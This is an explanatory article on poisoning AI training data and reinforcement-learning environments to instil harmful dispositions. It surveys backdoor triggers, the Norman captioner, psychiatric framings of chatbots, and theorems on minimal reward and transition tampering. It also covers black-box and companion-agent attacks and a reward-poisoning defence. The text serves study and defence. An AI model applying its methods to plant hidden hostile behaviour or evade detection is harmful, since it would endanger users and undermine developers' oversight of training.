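# Poisoned training environments and data that teach AI systems harmful psychological behaviour

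## What it means to poison an AI system's behaviour

Poisoning an AI system means tampering with what it learns from so that it develops behaviour that the attacker wants and its developers do not. This is possible because modern AI systems learn their behaviour from data and feedback rather than from rules written by developers, so anyone who can influence the data or feedback has some influence over the result. An attacker may want only a narrow error, such as a spam filter that lets one sender through, or may try to give a system a lasting disposition, such as a tendency to deceive people or treat them with contempt. A psychological behaviour is a stable pattern of this second kind, one that people would call a trait or a disorder in a human. The term refers to what a system says and does, and does not imply that the system feels anything.

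### Training, and where an attacker could enter

The main systems at issue are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Each error slightly changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) point out in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* that this text includes clinical textbooks, questionnaires and first-person reports. Pretraining therefore exposes the model to descriptions of most kinds of human behaviour, including disordered behaviour.

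Fine-tuning comes afterwards and uses far less data. Developers choose or write examples of the behaviour they want, often questions paired with good answers, and training adjusts the weights until the model's answers resemble the examples. This turns a general text predictor into an assistant with a recognisable manner.

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and learns to repeat whatever earned high rewards, without being given answers to imitate. It learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing the next action. The action may be a move in a game or a reply to a user. For a language model that operates software, it may be one step among many, with a reward that depends on how the whole episode ends. Some systems trained with reinforcement learning have never processed text.

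An attacker can interfere at each stage of training. Pretraining text comes in large part from the public web, where anybody can publish. Fine-tuning examples often come from contractors, users or datasets that strangers have shared. In reinforcement learning, an attacker could corrupt the rewards, for instance as one of the raters who supply them, or could alter the environment's rules or the pages and files that the system finds in it. An attacker can also poison a system without access to the victim's own training, because many organisations start from a model that someone else has published. The attacker can train such a model and offer it for download.

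Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker's examples are called poisoned, and the rest are called clean. Environment poisoning means deliberately altering the world in which a system trains (its rewards, rules or content) for the same purpose. Both definitions require intent, so a carelessly designed reward is not poisoning, even though it may teach a system to cheat just as an attacker's would. Many experiments on harmful training were designed to study accidents, so their evidence about attacks is limited to indicating what someone could exploit.

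An attacker usually has reason to hide the poisoned behaviour. One way is to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, which might be a phrase, a date or a type of task. For example, a customer-service model might be courteous to everyone except customers who mention a certain trade union. Testers who never mention the union would not discover the problem.

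A user who instructs a chatbot to play a cruel character has not poisoned it, because the instruction sits in the context, the text that the model is currently processing, and a new conversation starts without it. Schulz and Scheuber call such a state "in-context" and call a state "lasting" if it survives a fresh start because it sits in the weights. They also distinguish abilities, what a machine can do when the situation calls for it, from dispositions, what it does when its abilities are intact. In these terms, a poisoner with psychological aims wants a lasting change of disposition. The model's abilities survive, which is arguably part of the danger, because people have little reason to look closely at a model that still does its work well.

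### Psychiatric terms for machines

The idea that a machine might be mentally disordered is older than today's chatbots. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, sorted dangerous systems into eight categories, by whether they became dangerous before or after release and by which of four causes was responsible: deliberate action, mistakes, the system's surroundings, or changes the system makes to itself. He covered data poisoning in one sentence, noting that someone may knowingly train a system on unsafe datasets before release. He also suggested that after release someone might feed the system false information, or flip a sign in its objective so that a program meant to cure cancer tries to maximise the number of cases.

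Yampolskiy held that the deliberate cases are the worst, because a malicious designer can build in every flaw that might otherwise arise by accident. The argument is sound, but it concerns how bad a deliberately dangerous system could be, not how likely anyone is to build one. He also expected artificial minds to develop what people call mental illness, particularly sociopathy, by which he meant a lack of concern for others. He gave the mild example of IBM's Watson, which had learned to swear from bad data. He placed this remark among the dangers that arise independently, in systems that improve themselves, so the idea that someone might induce a disorder on purpose appears only if one reads two cells of the grid together.

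A year later, Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) considered AI that is made malevolent on purpose in *Unethical Research*. They observed that security researchers publish attacks as well as defences, whereas AI safety researchers had published hundreds of proposals for safe machines but, to their knowledge, nothing on how to design a malevolent one. They listed who might want one, from armies and criminals to doomsday cults and unscrupulous safety researchers seeking funding. They withheld any details that would help such people and were neither obvious nor quick to fix. The rest is mostly about organisation, such as how a malevolent project would benefit from having no oversight board and keeping its source code secret. They wrote almost nothing about how training might instil malevolence.

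In *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI*, Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy (2018) made the full psychiatric proposal, that engineers should model harmful machine behaviour as disorders, diagnose it and treat it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system with roughly the range of human intelligence.) They reasoned that AI systems were becoming too complex for anyone to establish formally what they would do, and that psychiatry classifies and treats human disorders despite the same difficulty. Engineers would diagnose a disorder by detecting statistical deviations in behaviour and matching them against a catalogue like the manual that American psychiatrists use. The researchers suggested two treatments. One, modelled on behavioural therapy, was to retrain the system in controlled environments where new experiences could remedy the harmful ones.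 The other, modelled on medication, was to manipulate the system's reward signals from outside. They warned that cruder repairs, such as deleting harmful experiences from a system's memory, could change its behaviour for the worse.

In a brief passage that is important for environment poisoning, Behzadan and colleagues drew on an earlier philosophical article by Hutan Ashrafian to suggest that long runs of extremely negative rewards might cause behavioural disorders such as depression and post-traumatic stress disorder in a reinforcement learner. Their paper is a research agenda and contains no experiments. They did not have an attacker in mind, but anyone who controls the rewards could supply such a run on purpose. The proposed medication, in which an outsider manipulates the reward signal, is mechanically the same operation as environment poisoning, but it is meant to treat the learner.

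### Norman

In the same year, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology publicised the idea. They built Norman, a program that writes captions for pictures, and trained it on captions from a section of the forum site Reddit devoted to deaths. They then showed it Rorschach inkblots, the ambiguous shapes that psychologists have used to look for disordered thinking, and compared its captions with those of an ordinary captioning program. The project page, MIT Media Lab's *Norman*, described it as the "world's first psychopath AI".

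Norman's captions described dead bodies, blood and destruction in every image, according to the BBC's *Are you scared yet?*, while the ordinary captioner's were far more cheerful. A press report in the AI Incident Database gives one pair, in which the ordinary program's caption was "a black and white photo of a small bird" and Norman's was "man gets pulled into dough machine". According to the same report, for ethical reasons the researchers took only the captions from Reddit and used no real images of people dying. Iyad Rahwan, one of the three researchers, told the BBC that "data matters more than the algorithm."

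Norman demonstrates well enough that a program's output follows its data, but it is much weaker evidence about poisoning. Its makers controlled all the relevant training data, whereas an attacker usually has to rely on a few poisoned examples among many clean ones, and Norman doesn't show how many would be enough. It also had no trigger and no hidden behaviour. It could only describe pictures, so it had no way of treating anyone well or badly. Discover's *'Psychopath AI' Offers A Cautionary Tale for Technologists* made the related point that Norman had been exposed only to gore and had "no urge to kill".

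The inkblot test doesn't show that Norman is a psychopath either. When a person sees a corpse in a blot, the answer is informative because the same person could have seen a butterfly. Norman's training data gave it no such alternative. Its captions reflect the contents of its training set, and the word "psychopath" makes that description more vivid without adding information.

### What the terms can claim

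Norman's captions resulted from its training, but some more recent papers apply psychiatric terms to models that the researchers have not altered. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026) addressed commercial chatbots as psychotherapy clients. They asked the chatbots open questions from a list written for therapists, then gave them standard psychological questionnaires. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini produced life stories that described pretraining as a chaotic childhood and reinforcement learning as punishment. Claude repeatedly declined the role, stating that it had no feelings.

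Khadangi and colleagues followed this up with 525 sessions under different conditions. In 100 of them, the interviewer's manner varied while the questions stayed the same. Each of these sessions ended with the GAD-7, a seven-item anxiety questionnaire on which a score of 10 or more out of 21 indicates at least moderate anxiety in a person. The mean score was 13.1 with a warm interviewer, 14.0 with one who reflected and reframed each answer in the style of cognitive therapy, and 0.04 with a neutral one. It was zero with an interviewer who declined emotional engagement, excluding one session in which the model refused every item. The models named the questionnaire correctly in all 100 sessions, so recognising the test cannot explain the difference.

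The chatbots' apparent anxiety vanished when the interviewer turned businesslike, which would puzzle a clinician if it happened with a human patient. Khadangi and colleagues claim that the chatbots have a stable set of underlying themes (training, evaluation, constraint, shame), and that whether these are expressed as confession or as technical description depends on the interviewer's manner. They do not claim that the chatbots are anxious, and they make no claim about consciousness. Asking each question in a fresh conversation made little difference to how often the themes appeared (standardised difference 0.13, 95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.41). The themes also appeared in a mock performance review, with no therapist present.

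The models may have been imitating text about distress. Their training data contain therapy blogs, trauma memoirs and clinical worksheets, and a model asked about its early years can easily describe pretraining as its childhood. Khadangi and colleagues grant this, but argue that imitation does not explain why the models kept returning to the same few themes, or why each family of models had its own emphasis. This argument seems weaker than they take it to be. A chatbot asked about its past has little besides its training to mention, and a performance review invites talk about evaluation. The models may keep returning to the same themes because text about chatbots does too. The experiments varied the conversations and did not change the models' weights, so they do not test an attack on training or anything a poisoner could plant.

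Schulz and Scheuber turned the objection into something one can test. On their analysis, to say that a machine models a human disorder is to say that a state S of a machine M, which a history H produced, corresponds to a human psychiatric process P. They set a criterion for each part of the claim:

- **Cause.** H changed M. The evidence is a comparison with an identical copy of the machine that did not go through H, together with a record of whether the change outlasts a fresh start.
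- **Alternatives.** Nothing other than a process shared with people explains the change. For a language model the chief rival explanation is extrapolation from the text it learned from.
- **Correspondence.** The process is P and not some rival of P. The evidence is an intervention about which the competing theories of the human condition make different predictions.

The third criterion is the most demanding, and the illustration given for it comes from animal research. Dogs that had received shocks they could not control later failed to escape shocks that they could have ended. One theory was that the animals had learned that nothing they did mattered. Another was that passivity is the default response to prolonged shock, and that having control suppresses it. Both theories fitted decades of behavioural experiments, and the animals' resemblance to depressed patients could not have decided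 between them. An experiment on rats did. Researchers silenced a region of the prefrontal cortex while the rats were ending their own shocks. A day later these rats were as passive as rats that had never had control, which only the second theory predicts.

Schulz and Scheuber devised two tests for the second criterion. When text in the context induced the state, the first test is to ask models from other developers to forecast the result. They tried this on a 2025 study in which GPT-4's scores on an anxiety questionnaire rose into the high range after it processed stories of accidents and ambushes, then fell part of the way back after a relaxation text. Three outside models predicted the direction and size of both changes. The original experiment therefore cannot distinguish an anxious state from the model continuing a familiar kind of story in the familiar way. Forecasters cannot inspect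 a state that is in the weights, so the second test uses a "told copy", which is the same model before the training, with the training examples or an account of the training history placed in its context. If the told copy shows the same change, reading that material was enough to produce it. Schulz and Scheuber concede that the second test is weaker, because material in the context may not have the same effect as material in the weights.

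Their classification of how a state gets into a machine applies to poisoning, although they did not write it with attackers in mind. A state enters by description when the input names or shows it, by consequences when it follows from the outcomes of the machine's own actions, and by perturbation when an experimenter edits the weights or intervenes on the model's internal activity. Fine-tuning a model on cruel dialogues counts as description because the examples display the cruelty, even though training stores the result in the weights. Changing the rewards to favour cruelty counts as consequences, provided that nothing in the input describes the cruelty. Most data poisoning therefore works by description, and reward poisoning by consequences.

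The difference may matter even when the resulting behaviour looks the same. Schulz and Scheuber cite an experiment in which people learned to fear a face by receiving a shock after seeing it, by watching someone else receive one, or by being told to expect one. All the groups reacted alike when the face was visible, but when it appeared too briefly to be seen consciously, those who had only been told about the shock no longer reacted. By analogy, two models that look equally hostile in one test might behave differently in another, though a comparison between human skin responses and software is weak evidence.

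They then applied the criteria to 43 published studies. Eleven met the cause criterion in full and 25 in part. No study of a machine trained on text had tested and excluded extrapolation, and 13 of the 43 studies had data that supported an alternative explanation. Three tested a psychiatric theory against rival theories, none conclusively. Eleven of the 43 studies came from AI safety research. Eight of these worked by description alone and only one by consequences alone, so there is much less evidence about the effects of rewards. Two language models did the coding with no human check, and one of the 43 studies is Schulz's own preprint, so the counts are best treated as approximate.

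Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models*, tried to go beyond questionnaires by examining models' internal activity. They used the network theory of mental disorder, which holds that a disorder is a set of symptoms that sustain one another. For example, guilt can worsen low mood, which deepens hopelessness, which leads to more guilt. In twelve openly available models, they found internal features that track the expression of twelve symptoms of depression and mania. They could strengthen any of these features by adding a fixed pattern to the model's activity, a technique called steering.

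In each of the main experiment's 50 rounds, the model answered 30 questions about the symptoms. For each question it was shown only its previous answers to the other 29, so any influence had to pass from one symptom to another. Lee and colleagues steered one symptom for the first 25 rounds and then stopped. Activity spread to related symptoms and in many cases persisted after the steering ended, with depressive symptoms forming one cluster and manic symptoms another. Steering a single symptom also changed the model's behaviour in simulated social encounters and games. A model with a strengthened negativity bias made fewer helpful choices and more aggressive and deceptive ones. An instruction to respond normally worked less well when several symptoms were active than when only one was. Larger models followed such instructions better overall, but the added resistance from having several symptoms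 active was greater in larger models.

Lee and colleagues accept that pattern-matching lies behind some of this, but consider it compatible with their account of the mechanism that produces the patterns. They also say that nothing in their work implies that the models feel distress. If the models were merely keeping their text coherent, they argue, a single active symptom should be harder to correct than several. They found this in most of the models with fewer than 4 billion parameters (weights), but the reverse in larger ones. This is a real argument, but their answer to the suggestion that the model is playing a depressed character is less convincing. They object that "persona" is too loose a notion to test, but Schulz and Scheuber propose finding the internal feature that carries the character, removing it, and checking whether the behaviour remains. Schulz and Scheuber also observe that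 researchers usually compute steering patterns from texts about the target state, so the content comes from descriptions of that state even when researchers induce it by perturbing the model. Lee and colleagues derived their features from labelled sentences expressing the symptoms, so the clusters may reflect how people write about depression and mania. The study leaves undecided whether anything more is going on.

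Much of this dispute does not have to be settled to judge whether a poisoning attack has succeeded. An attack has succeeded if the planted material caused a lasting change in the model, and the cause criterion is enough to establish that. A model that abuses its users because training strengthened a villainous character it had learned from earlier text is still abusing them. The same reasoning applies to emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow training on a narrow kind of bad example. Some of the alternative explanations are still worth checking, because a defender will want to know whether the behaviour appears only with the wording of the planted data or whether training has damaged the model generally.

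Whether an AI system's harmful behaviour resembles a human disorder becomes important when someone proposes a cure. The success of behavioural therapy in people is a reason to expect results from the correctional training that Behzadan and colleagues had in mind only if the machine's state works as the patient's does. None of the 43 studies established that it does, so researchers have to test on poisoned models whether retraining removes a planted disposition.

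## What reinforcement learning theory proves about poisoned environments

In reinforcement learning, the rewards determine which behaviour is best. For a simple enough environment, theorists can therefore work out which behaviours an attacker could induce, which method would require the least tampering, and when no method would work. Their work assumes a deliberate attacker who picks a policy for the system to learn. It is not specific to psychological behaviour, because the mathematics is the same whether that policy is cruel or merely inefficient.

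### The attacker's problem

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations a learner can be in), a set of actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and transition probabilities P(s, a, s′), which give the chance that this action leads to state s′. For a warehouse robot, the states might be positions on the floor and the actions might be directions of travel, with a reward for each delivery and some chance of skidding into the wrong aisle. A policy π assigns an action to every state. Its score ρ(π) is its long-run average reward per step.

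Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, considered an attacker who knows all these quantities and has chosen a target policy, written π†. The attacker looks for the smallest change to the environment that makes π† the best policy by a margin ε. If only the rewards may change, the problem is to find new rewards R′ that

minimise ‖R′ − R‖

subject to ρ′(π†) ≥ ρ′(π) + ε for every other policy π,

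where ρ′ is the score under the new rewards. The first line stands for the overall size of the change, which one can measure as the largest single change, the sum of all changes, or the Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of their squares). The second line requires the target to beat every rival by at least ε. The margin matters because a learner that settles for slightly less than the best might otherwise end up with a rival policy.

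With two actions and 100 states, there are 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 policies other than the target, far too many to check. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the attacker only needs to make the target outperform the 100 policies that differ from it in a single state. They also assume that smaller changes are harder to detect. This is convenient but debatable, since a developer who monitors a few important rewards could notice a small change to those and miss a large one elsewhere.

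### One state and two actions

Suppose a learner faces the same situation at every step and can either cooperate, which earns 1.0, or attack, which earns 0.4. A poisoner wants attacking to earn 0.1 more than cooperating. Cooperating currently earns 0.6 more, so the poisoner has to shift the difference by 0.7. Under the Euclidean measure, the smallest change splits this shift equally between the two rewards. The reward for cooperating falls to 0.65 and the reward for attacking rises to 0.75, for a total change of √(0.35² + 0.35²), or about 0.49. If the poisoner can change only the reward for cooperating, that reward has to fall to 0.3, a change of 0.7.

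This example meets the conditions that Rakhsha and colleagues set. The target policy must always take the same action in the same state, and every policy must keep returning to every state. The second condition holds automatically here because there is only one state.

For larger environments they proved an upper and a lower bound on the cost. Both depend on a quantity χ(s, a), which measures how far the target falls short. To compute it, take a policy that follows the target everywhere except in state s, where it chooses a instead. Subtract the target's score from this policy's score, add ε, and divide by the share of time the policy spends in s. If the result is negative, χ is zero. The division is there because a changed reward affects the score only when the learner collects it, so a rarely visited state needs a larger change. The bounds are

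(α/2) × (the largest χ) ≤ cost ≤ ‖χ‖.

The number α, which lies between 0 and 1, is the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities of any two state-action pairs, so it is high when the learner's choices have little influence on where it goes next. In the one-state example, α is 1 and χ for cooperating is 0.7, so the size of the change the poisoner needs to make is between 0.35 and 0.7. If the poisoner counts only the largest single change, the equal split needs exactly 0.35, which is the lower bound. The bounds are usually looser. In the four-state world that Rakhsha and colleagues used for their simulations, α is 0.1, so by the same measure the upper bound is twenty times the lower.

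These bounds imply that a policy takes little tampering to teach if it already earns nearly as much reward as other policies. Teaching a learner slight rudeness that barely lowers its reward would take less tampering than teaching it violence that loses most of its reward.

If rewards can take any value, poisoning them can always succeed, and finding the poisoned rewards is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software solves efficiently. Limits on the rewards can make poisoning fail. If attacking had earned 0.05 and no reward could fall below zero, lowering the reward for cooperating could never have given attacking a lead of 0.1.

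### Changing where actions lead

Rakhsha and colleagues also considered an attacker who leaves the rewards alone and changes the transition probabilities. Each action gives the same reward as before but can lead to a different state. This attack has no effect in the one-state example, because there is no other state to reach. Adding states does not guarantee success either. If every action in every state gives the same reward, the learner has no reason to prefer one state to another, so changing the transitions cannot make the target policy better than other policies.

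When an attack on the transitions is possible, the proof constructs one by redirecting rival actions towards the state with the worst prospects under the target policy, leaving the target policy's own transitions unchanged. The proof requires the learner's loss from landing in that state to exceed the rival action's immediate reward by a sufficient margin. The attacker must also keep some fraction of every original transition probability, so that no part of the environment becomes unreachable. In the four-state world, attacks on the rewards succeeded at every margin tested, from 0 to 1, while attacks on the transitions became impossible above 0.85.

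An environment poisoned in this way can teach a learner hostility without increasing the reward for it. The reward for cooperation could also stay the same, with cooperation leading to states where little further reward is available. A developer who inspected only the rewards would find nothing wrong.

*Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020), an extended version of the work, lets the attacker change rewards and transitions together, with a separate penalty for each kind of change. To make a competing action less valuable, the attack changes where that action leads for as long as this lowers its value at a smaller penalty than cutting its reward would. It then cuts the reward to achieve the rest of the reduction. In simulations, the combined attack incurred a smaller total penalty than changing rewards or transitions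 alone. The paper also extends the theory to learners that value early rewards above later ones. This covers common methods such as Q-learning, where the learner estimates the long-run value of each action in each state.

### Tampering during learning

The attacks described so far take place in what Rakhsha and colleagues call the offline setting, where the attacker alters the environment first and the learner then works out the best policy for it. In the online setting, the learner starts without information about the rewards or transitions and discovers them by trying actions, while the attacker alters each result as it arrives. These alterations add up over time, which changes which attack requires the least total change.

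In the one-state example, the equal split requires the poisoner to change the reward by 0.35 at every step for as long as training lasts, because the poisoner has to keep raising the reward for attacking. Lowering only the reward for cooperating requires a larger change of 0.7, but only at steps where the learner cooperates. If the learner cooperates in 100 of 10,000 steps, the changes total 70, compared with 3,500 for the equal split.

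The general result applies to learners whose regret, the gap between the reward they have collected and what the best policy would have collected, grows more slowly than time. Their average loss per step therefore shrinks towards zero. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that an attacker can make such a learner follow a target policy on nearly every step without changing that policy's own rewards or transitions. The average size of the attacker's changes per step also shrinks towards zero, and the attacker doesn't need to know which learning algorithm is in use. A more efficient learner is, if anything, easier to attack, because it finds the highest-reward policy sooner. In the poisoned environment that is the target policy, so the attacker has to change less.

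### Environments that resist

Some environments withstand such attacks even when the learner has no defence. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied when an attacker can impose a target policy over T episodes with total tampering that grows more slowly than T. They considered linear Markov decision processes, where a list of numerical features describes each state and action, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features. Their test calculates ε*, the largest margin by which new weights can make the target policy's actions better than all others in the states it visits, while leaving that policy's rewards unchanged. If ε* is positive, an attack with such limited tampering exists. If it is zero or negative, none does, at least against one standard learning algorithm.

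A variation on the one-state example shows how an environment can resist poisoning. Suppose that the learner represents cooperating by the number 1.0 and attacking by 0.4, and estimates the reward for each by multiplying its number by a single learned weight, whose true value is 1. If the poisoner leaves the reward for attacking at 0.4, the learner's weight must be 1, so it estimates the reward for cooperating as 1.0, which is 0.6 more than for attacking. To make attacking look better, the poisoner would have to push the weight below zero by falsifying the reward for attacking itself, and would have to keep falsifying it whenever the learner attacked.

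Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues checked the test on three simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged robot run backwards. For each task, they used 100 environments the test classed as vulnerable and 100 it classed as robust. The attacker achieved the goal in 97% to 100% of the vulnerable environments and failed in 88% to 93% of the robust ones.

They conclude that this robustness remains a strong safeguard in applied systems, which goes beyond what they proved. The tasks are not linear, so a program first had to learn a linear description of each, and the same task could come out vulnerable in one run and robust in another. They acknowledge that the result is not guaranteed to carry over to the original environment. The test also covers only one target policy at a time. An attacker who wants a learner to be hostile would presumably accept any of many hostile policies, and an environment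 that resists one may not resist another.

### Attackers who know less

*Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (Li, Zhang and Wu, 2024) describes an attack that does not rely on the strong assumption that the attacker knows every reward and transition probability in advance. The attacker sits between the environment and the learner and alters the record of each step, inserting a false reward and sometimes a false next state drawn at random from those that could have followed. The attacker uses the records passing through to adjust both kinds of falsification until the target policy leads by the intended margin.

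The attacker still needs to know beforehand which states can follow each action in each state. Li and colleagues regard this as a mild requirement because the attacker could find out by watching. They tested the method in one small maze, where it taught a Q-learning agent to take a route through penalised squares. In each round, the environment supplied a result for every action in every square, far more than a learner exploring on its own would collect. They left open whether the method always converges, so the maze test shows that the attack can work but does not prove that it would work in other environments.

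Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues bound the attack cost when the attacker has to estimate the environment. The bound grows roughly as T to the power 0.75, where T is the length of training, so training for sixteen times as long multiplies it by about eight. The guarantee depends on many conditions, including a particular family of learners and enough data about the states that matter. If their procedure fails to find an attack, another method might still find one.

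### A hostile companion

Attackers may also have no access to the rewards or transitions. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who controls only another agent in the victim's environment. The victim learns the best response to this other agent, so changing the agent's behaviour changes the victim's effective environment, even though the environment's rules stay the same. The attacker again looks for the smallest change needed, now measured by how far the other agent departs from its normal behaviour.

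In their simplest example, the companion chooses a or b. The victim earns 1 for making the same choice, 0 for making the other, and some amount r between 0 and 1 for doing nothing. The companion normally chooses a, so the victim learns to choose a. The attacker wants the victim to do nothing instead. If the companion always made the same choice, the victim would learn to match it, so the attacker has to make the companion unpredictable. Even if the companion picks a and b with equal probability, either choice earns the victim 0.5 on average, so doing nothing can beat both choices by ε only if r is at least 0.5 + ε. An attacker who could change the rewards could instead raise r to 1 + ε.

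In human terms the victim has learned to withdraw from an erratic partner, though only because withdrawal is the best-paid response to that partner.

Mohammadi and colleagues proved that deciding whether an attack through a companion is possible is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. This offers little protection, because particular cases can still be easy. The problem is tractable, for example, if the companion's actions do not affect where the victim goes next and the target policy visits every state. Their search methods also found working attacks in several small simulated worlds. Attacks were harder when the attacker had only partial influence over the companion. They were also harder when the victim was less exact about finding its best response, because the target policy then had to outperform the alternatives by a larger margin.

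### A defence with a guarantee

*Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) shows how a learner that sees only the poisoned rewards can defend itself by assuming that the attacker changed the true rewards as little as possible, measured by Euclidean distance. Under this assumption, at least one other policy will score exactly the margin ε below the target policy. The learner can use policies at exactly this margin to work out which true rewards are possible. It then chooses the policy whose worst score across all those possible rewards is highest.

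In the one-state example, the learner receives poisoned rewards of 0.65 for cooperating and 0.75 for attacking. If it is told that the margin is 0.1, it can infer that the true rewards are 0.65 + x and 0.75 − x for some x of zero or more. Because x has no upper limit, always attacking could be arbitrarily bad. Cooperating and attacking half the time each earns 0.70 whatever x is, and no other policy has a better worst case. Under the true rewards, an undefended learner earns 0.4 and one that always cooperates earns 1.0. Banihashem and colleagues proved that, in general, a policy defended in this way earns at least as much under the true rewards as it appears to earn under the poisoned ones.

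The guarantee covers only reward, and the defended learner in the example still attacks half the time. The defender must also know the margin, or at least an upper limit for it. If the defender assumes at most 0.2 and the attacker uses 0.3, the learner adopts the target policy, just as it would without a defence. In the example, the larger margin would increase the size of the attacker's change to the rewards only from 0.49 to about 0.64. Setting a very high limit doesn't solve this, because an overcautious learner may give up the best policy even when nobody has tampered with the rewards. If 0.65 and 0.75 were the true rewards, the mixture would earn 0.05 less per step than the best policy.

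Banihashem and colleagues acknowledge that a strategic attacker could take the defence into account when choosing the margin, and they left attacks with a different structure to later work. One such attack is the online method that lowers the reward for cooperating and leaves the reward for attacking unchanged. It does not make the smallest possible change to the rewards, measured by Euclidean distance, so the true rewards fall outside the set that the defender considers and the proof no longer applies. Random noise added to the rewards after the attack also weakened the defence in simulations, because it hid the exact ties that reveal the tampering.

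### What changes with a large language model

Rakhsha and colleagues mention conversational agents as a case where an attacker might more naturally change transitions than rewards, with the conversation history as the state. This is a workable definition of the state, but a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible histories of 100 tokens. No attacker could list them, specify a target action for each and solve the optimisation problem. A linear model with shared features is more manageable, but the theorem then applies to the linear model and not to the system it approximates.

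The theorems also assume a learner that finds the best policy, or comes steadily closer to it. Reinforcement learning on a language model starts from what pretraining and fine-tuning have produced, and can reinforce only what the model does. A model that never produces a hostile reply can't be rewarded for one, so an attack that must succeed in theory could fail in practice. The calculated minimum effort for an attack could also be too high, because a learner that doesn't optimise fully might pick up a harmful habit from rewards that never made that habit the best policy.

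The theory's largest omission is generalisation. In the basic theory, a policy is a table with a separate entry for each state, so a learner that comes to attack in one state does not become more likely to attack in another. The tabular theorems therefore cannot represent a psychological behaviour, which would have to carry over to new situations. In a language model, the same weights produce the responses to every input, so tampering with a few situations might change behaviour in many others, and an attacker would then need to tamper with far less than the theory suggests. Shared weights can also obstruct an attacker, as they did in the example with a single weight. The theorems do not establish which effect will dominate in a large model, so researchers have to train models in harmful environments and test them in situations outside the training.

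## Experiments with training environments that reward harm

Few researchers have trained a system in a harmful environment and then tested its behaviour somewhere else. Early studies trained small agents in simple games and measured their behaviour in those same games. Later studies trained language models, and some tested them on unrelated tasks. Most of this research concerns environments that go wrong by accident, though a few studies from 2025 and 2026 rewarded or planted harm on purpose.

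### Aggression and addiction in games

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, built a game called Gathering, in which two agents collect apples on a small grid. An apple earns one point and grows back after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a set time. Hitting the other agent earns no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself while the other agent is gone.

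The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a hit agent stayed out. They trained agents for 40 million steps under each combination and measured how often they fired while both agents were in play. Agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or removals were longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When an agent's rate of fire changed later, it almost always rose.

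An attacker who wanted aggressive agents could therefore slow the regrowth of the apples without changing any rewards. Leibo and colleagues wanted to model how conflict arises among people who share a resource, not to study attacks.

The agents' design also affected their behaviour. Agents with larger neural networks fired more often, probably because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than walking to an apple. In a second game, Wolfpack, Leibo and colleagues found that larger networks cooperated more. Two hunters in that game get a larger reward if they are close together when one of them catches the prey, and hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards were also more aggressive in Gathering, since removing a rival brings more apples only later. Even these agents did not learn to attack when apples grew back faster than one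 agent could collect them.

"Aggression" here means the rate of firing in Gathering. The researchers matched agents from different training conditions against one another, but always within the same game, and these agents could only move around a grid and fire. The experiment therefore shows that an environment can produce aggression, but it did not test whether the aggression would appear anywhere else.

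A year later, the three researchers who had proposed diagnosing machines as if they were psychiatric patients tried to produce a disorder. Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used the game Snake, in which a snake grows as it eats seeds and dies if it hits a wall or itself. They added a "drug" that gives k times the reward of a seed but lengthens the snake by u squares instead of one. A longer snake is harder to steer, so the drug offers more reward now at the cost of reward later. They defined addiction as compulsive pursuit of the short-term reward at the expense of the long-term total, and derived a condition that guarantees it:

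(k − 1)/γ > n² − L₀.

Here γ is the weight the learner gives to the next step's reward relative to the current step's, n is the width of the grid, and L₀ is the snake's starting length. The right-hand side is the most seeds the snake could eat.

The experiment used three versions of the game to train agents. In the first, the drug had no effect. In the second, it gave four squares of growth and 1.5 times the reward of a seed. In the third, it gave eight squares of growth and six times the reward of a seed. Agents in the first version scored highest. Those in the other two ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not significant.

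The results do not support Behzadan and colleagues' conclusion that addiction in such agents is feasible. They chose the third version to satisfy their condition, but it does not. With their values (an 8 × 8 grid, a starting length of 4 and γ of 0.9), k would have to exceed 55, but they set it to 6. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so addiction could still have appeared. The scores are poor evidence that it did, because a drug that lengthens the snake makes the game harder for any player. The agents in the drug versions had also settled into mediocre play, which the researchers suggest better exploration could fix.

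The drug in Snake also differs from the drug in the theory of human addiction adapted for the experiment. In that theory, a drug produces a false signal of unexpected reward that learning can never cancel, so the value a person attaches to the drug keeps rising. The drug in Snake is just a larger reward, which the learner can learn to predict like any other. Someone poisoning a training environment could exploit the temptation to take it, but we learn little from the experiment about whether a machine can become addicted.

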